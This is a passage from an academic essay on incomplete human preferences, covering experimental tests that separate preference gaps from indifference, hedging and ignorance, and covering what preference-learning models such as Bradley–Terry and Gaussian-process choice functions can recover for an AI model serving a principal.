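Suppose a principal is considering job offers A, B and A+, where A+ is the same job as A with more money. She would accept either job from a menu of A and B, only A+ from a menu of A and A+, and either job from a menu of A+ and B. From a menu of all three, she would accept A+ or B but not A. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard assumption that if she accepts both A and B from one menu, she cannot accept B and reject A from another menu that contains both. But her choices make sense if she has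 a preference gap between B and the other two jobs. She rejects A because A+ is better, and that gives her no reason to reject B.

Eliaz and Ok replace the standard axiom with a weaker one. A person may reject an option only if she accepts another option from the same menu and never chooses the rejected one when that other option is available. The principal never chooses A when A+ is available, so the principal's choices satisfy the weaker axiom. Two options then count as indifferent only if they are interchangeable in every menu. Karni and Vierø describe this definition as equivalent to their own, so A and B fail it too.

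To apply this theory, an experimenter has to get people to reveal all the options they would accept. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people at the University of St Andrews choose as many gift cards as they liked from each of 50 menus. At the end, a computer picked one menu for each person. Those who had selected only some of the cards on that menu now chose one, and lost part of their cash payment if they had not selected it earlier. Those who had selected every card received one at random. Anyone with a strict preference therefore had a reason not to select everything.

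Subjects selected both items from about 16 per cent of the two-item menus. For each person, Gerasimou then looked for the complete ranking, with ties allowed, that fitted their choices with the fewest discarded. For 100 of the 138 subjects, he discarded no more than 15 of the 50 choices, and 83 per cent of these people had at least one tie. In Eliaz and Ok's theory, the choices that reveal a gap conflict with every complete ranking, so this procedure can hide the gap by discarding at least one of them as a "mistake". Some of the ties he found may therefore be gaps.

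Price lists repeat the small improvement many times. In an experiment by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), each list compared one lottery with a guaranteed sum of money that rose slightly from row to row. In every row, subjects said they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or unsure. A person who is unsure at £5, £6 and £7 cannot be indifferent at all three sums. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 87 per cent of subjects used the "unsure" answer.

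Subjects who were unsure in several rows also had to give a "best estimate" of the sum at which they would switch. Only this estimate affected what they received, so they had no financial reason to report the rest of the range accurately, as Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. Asking for an estimate also assumes that the subject has an exact switching point, whereas a person may be unsure over a range of sums because she has no exact value for the lottery. The list itself may affect the answers too. Holden (2026) finds in *Decision Imprecision and the Measurement of Preferences in Multiple Price Lists* that people who decide less precisely tend to switch at intermediate points.

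Like the philosophical argument, the small improvement test counts against indifference but does not distinguish a preference gap from a wide margin of error. It is also hard to run by only watching someone's choices, since an assistant may never see its principal choose between A+ and A, and then between A+ and B. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (2025), by Mauricio Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro, studies observers who cannot control which options people choose between. It shows that checking whether a set of choices fits a single preference ranking becomes computationally hard once the ranking can be incomplete.

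### Paying to postpone

A person who already knows which option she prefers has no reason to pay for a delay. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer used this idea in 2006, when they let subjects pay to postpone choosing between a lottery and a sure sum of money. The sums at which a subject postponed give a range for the value of the lottery. Karni and Vierø explain that Danan and Ziegelmeyer measured incompleteness by dividing the width of this range by the difference between the lottery's two prizes. If someone postpones at every sum from £7 to £9 when the prizes are £20 and nothing, the measure is 0.1.

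Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran a similar test with real goods. Subjects at St Andrews saw menus drawn from five headsets that cost about the same but differed in brand, features and sophistication. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each subject returned to one randomly selected menu and made a final choice, and one subject in four won the headset she chose. In the first experiment, winners started with £7 and lost £1 if they had postponed the choice, or £4 if they switched from a headset they had chosen earlier. In the second, they started with £8 and lost 50p for postponing or £6 for switching.

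Nielsen and Rigotti report that 35 per cent of the subjects who could postpone choosing did so. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that when subjects who could postpone did choose, they generally chose more consistently than subjects who always had to choose. Most of the people who postponed best fit a model in which a person chooses only if one option beats all the others, and otherwise waits. People who postponed also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness than people who never postponed.

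People probably postpone when two headsets seem close in value, which is also when a person with a complete ranking would make the most mistakes. Skipping those choices will make the rest look more consistent whether or not people have gaps, so the greater consistency does not show that gaps cause the inconsistency in forced choices.

A person may also pay to postpone because she expects to learn what she wants. David Kreps formalised this preference for flexibility in 1979. Someone who is unsure of her future tastes values a larger menu today because it lets her choose once she knows them. Suppose a subject in the first headset experiment thinks the wireless headset is equally likely to turn out to be worth £5 more or £5 less to her than a wired one. If she chooses now, she will be wrong half the time and pay £4 to switch, an expected loss of £2. Postponing costs £1, so she should postpone,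 even though she has a complete ranking of her options at every moment.

Subjects in the first experiment had reason to expect such learning because they could try on the headsets before their final choice. In the second, they could not inspect anything and received no new information, so learning about the headsets was an unlikely motive for postponing. They could still use the time to think, however. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that people in the forced group learned their preferences through introspection alone, and they acknowledge that postponement alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

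In *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* (2017), Leonardo Pejsachowicz and Séverine Toussaert model a person who has an incomplete ranking of menus and keeps her options open when she cannot rank them. Her behaviour shows a preference for flexibility of the kind Kreps described. Someone who sees only that she pays to keep both jobs available therefore cannot tell whether she expects her tastes to change or cannot compare the jobs.

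Another weakness of the test, for an assistant, is that willingness to pay for a delay is better evidence that a person expects to find a preference than that she has a lasting gap. If her incompleteness is tentative, in Sen's sense, she has a good reason to pay for time. If it is assertive, she does not expect more time to help and would pay only to avoid an unpleasant task.

### Leaving the choice to chance

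A person who prefers A to B should refuse to let a coin decide between them. If she is indifferent, she should not mind whether a coin decides. If she has a preference gap, a coin may be as good a way to choose as any, and she may still accept it after a small improvement to one option.

Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva gave people the same choice between lotteries several times. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 70 per cent changed their answers across repetitions. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that many were also willing to pay a small sum to have a coin decide, which suggests that they were varying their choices deliberately. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva let subjects set the probability of receiving each option, in steps of 0.1, in every row of a price list. Between 50 and 75 per cent randomised in a way that fits imprecise preferences, often over a wide range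 of sums. Agranov and Ortoleva note that the same behaviour fits some theories of complete preferences, in which a person prefers a mixture to either of its parts.

A person who prefers a mixture of two options to either one alone may be sensibly hedging, and her preferences may still be complete. Suppose nobody knows how many balls in an urn are red and how many are black. A bet on either colour may have poor odds, but if a fair coin decides which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is exactly one half. A cautious person may therefore prefer the coin to either bet.

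Cettolin and Riedl tried to separate hedging from preference gaps in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019). Subjects compared a bet on an urn of unknown composition with a series of lotteries that had the same prizes and known odds. They could also choose an even mixture of the two. About half of the participants behaved in a way that was inconsistent with having complete preferences that satisfy certainty independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same known lottery never changes how they compare. Someone with such preferences might choose the mixture at the one set of odds where the bet and the lottery tied, but not over a range of odds.

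Because hedging violates certainty independence, Cettolin and Riedl also checked whether subjects would pay to keep the mixture. Someone who hedges prefers the mixture and should be willing to pay something for it, while someone who uses it only because she cannot compare the options need not. About half of the subjects behaved as a variant of Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences predicts. Cettolin and Riedl rule out mistakes, misperceived odds, and differences too small to notice as explanations. However, someone who likes hedging only a little may also refuse to pay if the lowest available price is more than the mixture is worth to her.

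Halevy and colleagues designed a test that does not depend on a price. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. For each bet, they gave either one probability or a range, which was compared with the chance of winning a randomly drawn lottery. If the lottery's chance was below the range, they received the bet. If it was above, they received the lottery, and if it was inside, a coin toss decided between the two. They could also choose any random mixture of the bets on the left and right shapes.

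Suppose a student's range for each bet runs from 0.45 to 0.55. When the lottery has a 0.55 chance of winning, she chooses an even mixture of the left bet and the lottery over the lottery alone, and does the same with the right bet. If she has complete preferences and likes hedging, she should also find an even blend of these two mixtures at least as good as the lottery alone. The blend gives her the lottery half the time and each bet a quarter of the time. Exactly one of the bets wins, so her chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.525. She would have to accept a 52.5 per cent chance of the prize when she could have 55 per cent, which a liking for hedging cannot explain.

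Students mixed the two bets in 63 per cent of rounds. Indifference could explain 32 per cent of these cases and hedging another 38 per cent, but neither could explain the remaining 30 per cent. About 73 per cent of students had at least one round in which no complete preference of this general kind could explain their choices. Halevy and colleagues attribute these choices to incompleteness, although a student who broke one of the study's other, weaker assumptions could also have made them.

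Students responded differently to an apparent tie than to a difficult comparison. Two of the rounds used almost the same areas, but one showed squares and the other rectangles. Students picked the larger shape about equally often, 58 per cent of the time for squares and 55 per cent for rectangles, so their success rates alone would not have revealed the difference. Half of them gave each bet a probability of exactly 0.5 for squares, which need only a comparison of one side. Only 18 per cent did so for rectangles, which require weighing height against width, and 54 per cent gave at least one range.

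Of the tests described so far, this one does the most to rule out indifference and hedging, but it also shows most clearly that this does not rule out ignorance. One of the two shapes is larger, and every student would rather win money than not, so anyone who measured the shapes would know which bet to take. The students' preferences between the bets were incomplete only because they did not know which shape was larger. An assistant that saw the same behaviour in its principal could conclude that she was neither indifferent nor hedging, but she might still be missing a fact that would settle her choice.

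### What the choices of a whole population can show

All of these tests require a subject to do something unusual, such as declining or randomising. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021) ask what ordinary choices reveal when the data show only how many people chose each option. In their model, each option has a lower and an upper utility for each person. A person prefers A to B only if A's lower utility exceeds B's upper utility. If the two utility ranges overlap, she cannot compare the options and may choose either.

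Suppose 60 per cent of voters choose A and 40 per cent choose B, and everyone who prefers one candidate votes for that candidate. Some or all of A's voters may have been unable to compare the two, so the share who prefer A could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. The same is true of B's voters, so we can't tell from the totals alone whether all, some or none of the voters had a preference.

Researchers can narrow this range with an instrument, which is something that changes how people choose without changing what they prefer. Beresteanu and Rigotti use the order of names on the ballot in two 2018 races for the Ohio Supreme Court. The order varied between precincts, and the ballot did not show the candidates' parties. Suppose, with invented figures, that A receives 55 per cent of the vote when listed first and 48 per cent when listed second. If voters in the two groups of precincts have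 similar preferences, at most 48 per cent prefer A, because those who do would vote for A in either position. Similarly, at most 45 per cent prefer B, so at least 7 per cent must lack a preference.

This result rejects the claim that everyone has complete preferences without requiring anyone to report a gap. It relies partly on the assumptions that exact indifference almost never occurs and that voters with a preference never tick the wrong name. Ignorance could also explain the gaps. Many voters know nothing about candidates for a state court, and more than 20 per cent of those who went to the polls skipped these races. Beresteanu and Rigotti themselves include too little information about the options, or about one's own preferences, among the causes of incompleteness. The method also doesn't identify which voters in a population lack a preference, so an assistant could use it to set a starting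 probability that its principal has a gap, but not to determine whether the principal has one.

### When one person passes several tests

Each test has different rival explanations, so combining tests rules out more of them than any single test does. The table shows what we would expect, under each explanation, from a principal who has not ranked two options.

| Explanation | Declines to rank them? | Still undecided after a small improvement? | Pays to postpone? | Accepts a coin toss over a range of improvements? |
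|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | No, she calls them equal | No | No | No, only at the exact tie |
| A complete ranking with occasional mistakes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| A liking for hedging | No | No | No | Yes, and may pay for it |
| Doubt that she expects to resolve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Doubt that she does not expect to resolve | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A lasting gap | Yes | Yes | No, unless she dislikes choosing | Yes |

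If the principal declines to rank the offers, stays undecided after a raise, and accepts a coin toss over a range of salaries, the first three explanations become unlikely. If she also passes the remaining test by paying to postpone the choice, the best explanation is that she expects to resolve her doubt. If she instead refuses to pay for more time, her behaviour best fits a lasting gap.

Suppose the assistant thinks doubt and a lasting gap are equally likely. It also thinks she would refuse to pay 80 per cent of the time if she had a gap and 40 per cent of the time if she were in doubt. These figures are invented. If she refuses, the probability of a gap rises from 50 to 67 per cent, and if she pays, it falls to 25 per cent. The other three tests may not change the probability, because a person in doubt is about as likely to pass them as a person with a gap.

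The last two rows of the table differ only in whether she might pay because she dislikes choosing, and that does not help to separate them, because someone who has a preference but has given up looking for it behaves like someone who has none. She might be able to tell the assistant which describes her, but these experiments did not test whether people can. None of them offered separate answers for "I have a ranking but don't know it" and "I have thought about it, and neither is better, nor are they equal". Nielsen and Rigotti came closest by separating "I don't know" from "exactly the same", but both kinds of undecided subject would have had to choose "I don't know".

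Repeating a choice would not reliably separate a preference gap from uncertainty. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) examine how people choose when they see the same menus repeatedly without feedback. They consider two explanations that involve no gap. People may be learning to choose in line with a complete ranking, or they may be indifferent between some options and switch freely between them. Answers that settle over time suggest that the principal was in doubt, but answers that keep changing could reflect indifference, doubt or a gap.

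A better experiment would add a question to the design that Costa-Gomes and colleagues used. People who could not rank two headsets would first say "neither" if they thought they had no preference to discover, or "I don't know" if they thought they had one. A random half would then try the headsets on and take a week to think, while the other half would answer again at once. If people who had said "neither" were much less likely to form a stable ranking after the week than people who had said "I don't know", an assistant would have some reason to take its principal's description of her preferences seriously. The result would apply less well to choices like careers, because a principal cannot try out ten years of each option before choosing.

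## What preference-learning systems can recover from human comparisons

Most preference-learning systems learn from forced choices, which provide much weaker evidence than these experiments do. Designers need to know whether such data, or the richer answers that some researchers now collect, can distinguish a preference gap from a preference that the system has too little data to learn.

### Forced choices and a single score

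In the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the chance that a person picks one option over another depends on the difference between their scores. If the principal picks A in 73 of 100 comparisons with B, A's best-fitting score is about one point higher than B's.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) describes a more general version called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(rU), where U is the choice's expected utility and r measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When r is zero, she picks at random, and as r grows, she picks the best option more often. Her choices between two options depend only on the product of r and the difference in utility. A principal who values A two points more than B and has an r of 0.5 picks A 73 per cent of the time, and so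 does one who values A one point more and has an r of 1. A near-even split may therefore come from indifference, a gap, a weak preference, or a strong preference that she acts on unreliably.

A system can at least track how much it has left to learn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) does this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Here the functions are candidate utility functions, and each new comparison makes some of them less likely or rules them out. In a simulated example with a hidden utility function, the range of plausible utilities is wide after 8 comparisons and much narrower after 30. This separates preferences the system has learned from those it has not. But if the principal picks A one day and B the next, no single utility function fits both answers.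 The designers then have to add random noise to the model, and the system will treat any incomparability in her preferences as part of that noise.

The choice of comparisons matters as well as their number. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If c is the loss from treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − c is the loss from failing to treat someone who is, the doctor's best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If test results always settled the diagnosis, every competent doctor would make the same decisions, and no number of cases would reveal c. But if a doctor sees many uncertain cases and starts treating at a probability of 20 per cent, then c is 0.2, and she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad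 as needless treatment. Similarly, if an assistant has only seen its principal choose between jobs where one was better on both pay and free time, it knows nothing about how the principal trades them off.

The analysis assumes that the doctor has one exact c, so it cannot describe the values of a doctor who finds any threshold from 10 to 30 per cent permissible. Such a doctor might treat one patient at 15 per cent and send another home at 25. Laidlaw and Russell also study imperfect decision makers, but in their model these people still have an exact c. They consider only some of the possible rules and follow the best of these for that c.

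### A new weight for every forced choice

Benavoli and colleagues work out how a principal with a gap would look to a system that collects forced choices. They suppose that she has two utility functions and ranks two options only when both functions agree. If she has to choose between options that the functions rank differently, she draws a weight w at random, scores each option as w times the first utility plus 1 − w times the second, and picks the higher score. She draws a new weight for each choice. The weights have an average of t and cluster more tightly around it as a number s grows. When s is large, she picks x over y with a probability of about

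Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ), where τ = √(t(1 − t)/s).

Here d₁ and d₂ are x's leads over y on the two utilities, and Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve, with Φ(0) equal to one half. The top of the fraction is x's average lead, and the bottom is the amount of noise in her choice. (The condition that the paper displays for incomparability contains a sign slip. The two utilities have to disagree, so d₁ and d₂ must have opposite signs.)

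Suppose instead that job offer A scores 7 on pay and 3 on free time, while B scores 3 and 7, and that these scores are the two utilities. If t is 0.5 and s is 25, τ is 0.1. Offer A leads B by 4 on pay and trails by 4 on free time, so its average lead is zero and the principal picks it half the time.

Suppose A+ scores 0.2 more than A on both pay and free time. Its leads over B are 4.2 and −3.8, which average 0.2. The noise is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so she picks A+ over B with probability Φ(0.2/0.8), or 60 per cent. Against A, both leads are 0.2, so A+ is better at every weight. The noise is zero because the leads are equal, and she always picks A+.

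Compare a second principal, who has a single utility function, holds A and B equally good, and chooses with a constant noise of 0.8.

| Forced choice | Two utilities, new weight each time | One utility, constant noise |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 50% |
| A+ over B | 60% | 60% |
| A+ over A | 100% | 60% |

The second principal picks A+ over A only 60 per cent of the time because A+ leads A by the same amount as it leads B. The Bradley–Terry model has the same property because it depends only on the difference between two scores. A system could therefore notice fairly quickly that neither constant-noise model fits the first principal. If she picked A+ over A with a probability of 0.6, she would do so ten times in a row about 0.6 per cent of the time. She might remember and repeat her first answer, so the system should use ten different pairs of the same kind.

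This evidence exists only because she draws a new weight each time. Benavoli and colleagues mention research in which people first reject clearly worse options and then apply a secondary criterion to the rest. If a principal with a gap always uses the same secondary criterion, such as taking the higher salary, she picks A over B every time and still does when B offers a little more free time. Her forced choices then look like a firm preference for A.

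### Noise that grows with the trade-off

Ten picks of A+ over A would be evidence against constant noise but not against complete preferences. The formula above can also describe a single utility function, the average of the two, with noise equal to 0.1 × |d₁ − d₂|. The noise is then larger when the options involve a larger trade-off.

Suppose a third principal gives pay a weight of exactly one half but misjudges that weight, typically by about 0.1 in either direction. If the weights she acts on follow the same distribution as the first principal's random weights, the two will choose each option with the same probability in every pair. No number of comparisons will then let the system tell her errors apart from the improvising of the first principal, who has no exact weight. This is the statistical version of Donald Regan's objection to the small-improvement argument, that ignorance would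 produce the same verdicts as incomparability.

Having the system learn a person's biases along with her preferences does not solve the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss this proposal and a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that limits what it can achieve. Without assumptions about which mistakes people make, even a rule that favours simpler models cannot exclude absurd explanations, such as that a person is trying to satisfy her preferences as little as possible. Designers therefore need evidence from outside the choices. For example, if the principal's picks became more consistent after a trial month in a demanding job, it would be somewhat more likely that she had been misjudging a weight she already had, though she might also have formed a new preference.

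Benavoli and colleagues' result supports the claim that a system trained on forced choices can mistake incomparability for noise. They go further than the result supports when they conclude that current alignment procedures are flawed from the start because they force people to choose. The result doesn't show how much of the noise in existing data comes from incomparability.

### Disagreement between people

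Training data for language models usually combine the choices of many annotators. If half of them always pick A and half always pick B, a Bradley–Terry model gives A and B equal scores, as it would for one principal who picks at random.

Recording who gave each answer and asking everyone twice would show whether answers vary between people or within each person. Annotators with firm preferences would mostly repeat their first answer, while about half of those who pick at random would change it. This would not show why a person's own answers varied.

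Drago and colleagues review several results on disagreement of this kind. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues showed in 2024 that one scalar reward function is not enough to represent a diverse group of users. In the same year, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues studied answers that depend on something missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they applied. In such cases, Bradley–Terry training implicitly ranks options by the Borda count, which adds up how often each option beats each of the others.

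The Borda count can misrepresent a single principal too. Suppose she has no settled way to trade pay against free time, so she judges by pay 60 per cent of the time and by free time the rest. The system asks her equally often about every pair of offers from A, B and D, where D is slightly worse than B on both pay and free time. By pay, she ranks A first, then B, then D. By free time, she ranks B first, then D, then A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and always beats D, so its win rates add up to 1.4. The trained system therefore ranks B above A, although she picks A over B more often than not. If the designers had left D out of the comparisons, the system would have ranked A above B.

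Ryan Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2025) preserve disagreement among annotators by treating the preferences of different groups as separate objectives. For an assistant with a single principal, disagreement among other people suggests which choices are likely to be hard, but the principal and each of those people may still have a firm preference.

### Adding "incomparable" as an answer

Designers can also let people give more informative answers. Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1970, and Drago and colleagues add "incomparable" as a further answer. Their model gives each of the four answers a score, and the probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. If there are two objectives, and A leads B by d₁ on the first and d₂ on the second, the scores are as follows.

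| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A is better | (d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| B is better | −(d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| Indifferent | α |
| Incomparable | γ·\|d₁ − d₂\|/√2 + β |

The number α measures how readily the person calls two options equal. The number γ measures how much a conflict between her objectives increases her tendency to answer "incomparable", and β measures that tendency when there is no conflict. The system has to learn all three numbers and the objectives from her answers.

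This example uses the invented values γ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = −0.5. A* is A with two more points on each objective.

| Comparison | Leads | First is better | Second is better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (4, −4) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 18.1% | 68.5% |
| Two identical jobs | (0, 0) | 18.8% | 18.8% | 51.0% | 11.4% |
| A* and A | (2, 2) | 68.1% | 1.2% | 25.1% | 5.6% |
| A* and B | (6, −2) | 36.0% | 0.7% | 13.3% | 50.0% |
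| A job far better on pay and slightly worse on free time | (100, −1) | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The model reproduces the small improvement test, since the principal usually prefers A* to A but is still most likely to call A* and B incomparable. It also separates indifference from conflict, which the Bradley–Terry model can't do. In the last row, the objectives conflict, but one lead is so much larger than the other that she almost always states a preference.

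Many systems discard "incomparable" answers, and the model shows how much information this can lose. If engineers keep only the answers that name a better option, A* beats A and B 98 per cent of the time each. The two rates match because they depend only on the sum of the leads, so the remaining answers fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly and give no sign that A* is harder to compare with B than with A.

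### What the four answers determine

"Incomparable" answers make the model harder to fit. Engineers usually fit a model by searching for the parameters that minimise a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded answer. For the Bradley–Terry model, this penalty is convex in the difference between two scores, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. Drago and colleagues prove that when there are several objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex penalty.

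In the example above, if the principal calls A and B incomparable, leads of (4, −4) and (−4, 4) explain her answer equally well, each with a penalty of 0.38. Leads of (0, 0), halfway between them, explain it badly, with a penalty of 2.17. The penalty therefore has two valleys with a ridge between them, and in a larger problem a search may end in a valley that is not the deepest.

Drago and colleagues bound the error at any point where such a search might stop. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of answers grows. The other part does not, and is proportional to how often people answer "incomparable", so the guarantee is weakest for a principal who often gives that answer. With two objectives, one can find the best fit by solving a limited number of convex optimization problems. Drago and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists for three or more.

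Even unlimited data and a perfect fit leave some facts about the principal open.

| Number of objectives | What the answers determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One | Her utility function | Nothing further, but the model cannot represent conflict |
| Two | Her total utility and both objectives, apart from the scale of the conflict | Which objective is which, and that scale |
| Three or more | Her total utility and the relative size of the conflict in each pair | Which objectives conflict, and the scale of the conflict |

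The comparisons don't determine the scale, because γ and the size of the conflict always appear multiplied together. A principal with γ = 0.5 and leads of (4, −4) gives the same answers as one with γ = 0.25 and leads of (8, −8).

With three objectives, the system may also misidentify the conflict. Suppose offer A leads B by 3 points on pay, ties on free time and trails by 3 on location. Leads of about 1.7 on pay, −3.5 on free time and 1.7 on location have the same total and the same spread, so they predict the same answers. Rotating all of the principal's utilities in the same way leaves the predictions for every other pair unchanged too. The system could therefore correctly infer that she finds the two jobs hard to compare, but tell her that free time is the problem when she is actually torn between pay and location.

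Drago and colleagues illustrate this ambiguity with two and three objectives in a GridWorld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. The example shows what the mathematics leaves undetermined, but does not test whether people use the four answers as the model assumes.

### Whether the model can absorb confusion

In the model, "incomparable" answers come from conflict between objectives, and confusion and missing information are left out by design. But people will sometimes answer "incomparable" because they are confused or uninformed, and the fitting procedure still has to account for those answers. Only the parameters β and γ can raise the score for "incomparable" without changing the objectives.

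Confusion that is equally common in every comparison would raise β. To separate β from γ, the system needs comparisons of the same trade-off at different sizes, such as leads of (2, −2) and (4, −4). With the values used above, the score for "incomparable" minus the score for "indifferent" is −0.09 for the smaller trade-off and 1.33 for the larger. A straight line through these two values reaches −1.5 at a trade-off of zero, which equals β − α. The line's rise from that point equals γ times the size of the conflict. If confusion multiplied the odds of "incomparable" by the same factor in every comparison, the whole line would move up without changing slope.

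β can account for only a limited amount of confusion, because the model requires β to be zero or below and α to be above zero. These conditions keep the probability of an "incomparable" answer below 25 per cent when two options match on every objective. If confusing questions led a principal to give that answer more often than this for such options, the model could not fit her behaviour.

Ignorance is also unlikely to be spread evenly across comparisons. A principal who has never had a demanding job may not know how much she would miss her evenings. This matters little when two jobs offer similar hours, but a great deal when one offers much more pay and the other much more free time. She would answer "incomparable" more often as the trade-off grew, just as γ predicts for conflict, so the system would misclassify her ignorance as conflict.

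Missing information about one job would produce a different pattern. If she had heard only a rumour about the hours in offer A, she might call A incomparable with many other jobs but compare those jobs with each other easily. Designers could look for this pattern by adding a term for each option that would rise if the option received more "incomparable" answers than its scores predicted. They could then tell her the hours and ask again.

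The method has another weakness as a test for missing data, because it produces one best-fitting set of parameters without a measure of how far each could be wrong. It could give the same estimate, such as a 68.5 per cent chance of "incomparable", from ten of the principal's answers or from ten thousand.

### Learning which options a person would keep

The Gaussian-process method can supply that measure, because it also works with more than one utility function. Benavoli and colleagues apply it to choice functions, which take a set of options and return the one or more that the person would keep.

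In one example, the options are numbers between 1 and 9, and a simulated person keeps any option that is best on at least one of two hidden utilities. Offered 2.8 and 6.8, she keeps only 6.8, which scores higher on both utilities (9.47 and 3.05, against 7.25 and 1.79). Offered 5.2 and 6.8, she keeps both, because 5.2 scores lower on the first utility (9.10) but higher on the second (8.88). From 100 choices among 60 options, the method recovers both utilities, up to changes that leave their rankings intact. The simulated person followed the rule that the method assumes, so the example shows that the method can work but not that it would work on people.

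The result is a distribution over pairs of utility functions, and so a form of two-level model. Disagreement between the two functions represents a gap, and the spread of the distribution represents the system's uncertainty. Suppose the system estimates that offer A leads offer B by 4 under one function and by −4 under the other. If each estimate has a standard error of 1, the principal almost certainly has a gap. If each has a standard error of 4 and the errors are independent, the probability of a gap is only about 73 per cent, and each firm preference has a probability of about 13 per cent. More data would show whether the principal has a gap or a firm preference. Of the methods described so far, this one comes closest to separating a gap from missing data.

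Designers who fix the number of utilities in advance largely decide how readily the system will find gaps when data are scarce, though they might not notice they are doing so. Before the system has any data, each utility may be equally likely to favour A or B, independently of the others. A gap exists whenever any two utilities disagree, so the probability of a gap then starts at zero with one utility, 50 per cent with two and 75 per cent with three.

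The principal may also keep two options because she can't tell them apart, not because of a conflict. Benavoli and colleagues discuss this as limited discernibility, in which a person has one utility function but can't distinguish options whose utilities differ by no more than some threshold. They separate this from genuine incomparability, but the small improvement test may not. Suppose the threshold is 1, A has a utility of 5 and B has 5.9. She keeps both. If A is improved to 6.5, she picks it over the original A, which it beats by 1.5. But it beats B by only 0.6, so she still keeps both B and the improved A.

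A second improvement would separate the two explanations. She will pick the new version over the first improvement only if its utility exceeds 7.5, which puts it more than 1.6 points above B, so she will also choose it over B. With a constant threshold, two successive improvements that she can each notice always settle the choice. If she has two conflicting utilities, the choice can remain unsettled. For example, if A starts at 7 and 3 and gains 1.5 points on both utilities twice, it reaches 10 and 6, but B still beats it on the second utility with a score of 7. An assistant could run this test with a few questions. However, someone whose threshold is wider for very different jobs than for two versions of the same job could stay undecided after both improvements without having a gap in their preferences.

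In its basic form, the method also reports a gap when a principal keeps both offers because she is indifferent. It assumes that no two options have exactly the same utility, so the only explanation it allows for her choice is that her utilities conflict. Her responses to improvements should still show that the conflict is small.

### Why a Pareto front does not show a gap

Wang's objection also applies to a learned pair of utilities. Two options can both be on the Pareto front, the list of options that Pareto optimisation produces, without being incomparable. In one of his examples, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both on the front because the cake is better in one respect, but nobody finds the choice hard. Similarly, three apples and four oranges are on the same front as one apple and seven oranges, whether a shopper considers the bundles equally good or cannot rank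 them.

Finding the Pareto front can still be a useful first step. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating livers for transplant and compared their effects on deaths, regional fairness and transport distance. They could rule out policies that another policy beat on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Some of the remaining choices may be easy and others hard, but the front does not show which.

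The objection applies fully to a system whose two utilities are just pay and free time. That system would classify two jobs as incomparable even if one paid twice as much and required only one more hour of work a year. The objection applies less to utilities learned from the principal's choices. If she immediately takes a job that is 100 points better on pay and one point worse on free time, both learned utilities must rank that job first, so neither can measure free time alone. They have to be more like two permissible ways of weighing pay against free time, and disagreement between those is better evidence of incomparability.

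### Who could supply the labels

These methods require people to use answers such as "incomparable" correctly, and Wang doubts that a whole population could. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment suggests that people can tell a missing ranking from indifference, but it did not test whether they can tell a missing ranking from uncertainty about their own preferences.

Wang worries that trained experts would not represent everyone else, which is a serious objection to a system meant to serve the public. But an assistant for one principal needs only her labels, and it could explain the distinction to her with a few examples. Its designers might add a fifth answer, "I probably have a preference but don't know what it is", and score it separately, with the score rising as more information is missing. The assistant would still need evidence that she can distinguish this from having no preference.

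Wang points out that someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it all along, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have started without a preference and formed one by deliberating. So an assistant that asks for a label only after the principal has chosen may record a preference she did not have when she first faced the choice. To find gaps in her preferences, it would have to ask before she chooses, and again afterwards to learn whether she has formed a preference.

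Designers might instead ask a language model to predict which choices people would find incomparable. Wang thinks this is possible in theory but infeasible in practice, because the model would need many reliable human labels. He adds that studies of how language models choose usually assume complete preferences, while others count a choice as difficult when principles conflict. Such a conflict does not establish a gap in preferences, and neither does membership of a Pareto front. A model may also call a choice "hard" because people often write this about similar choices, without having compared the options.

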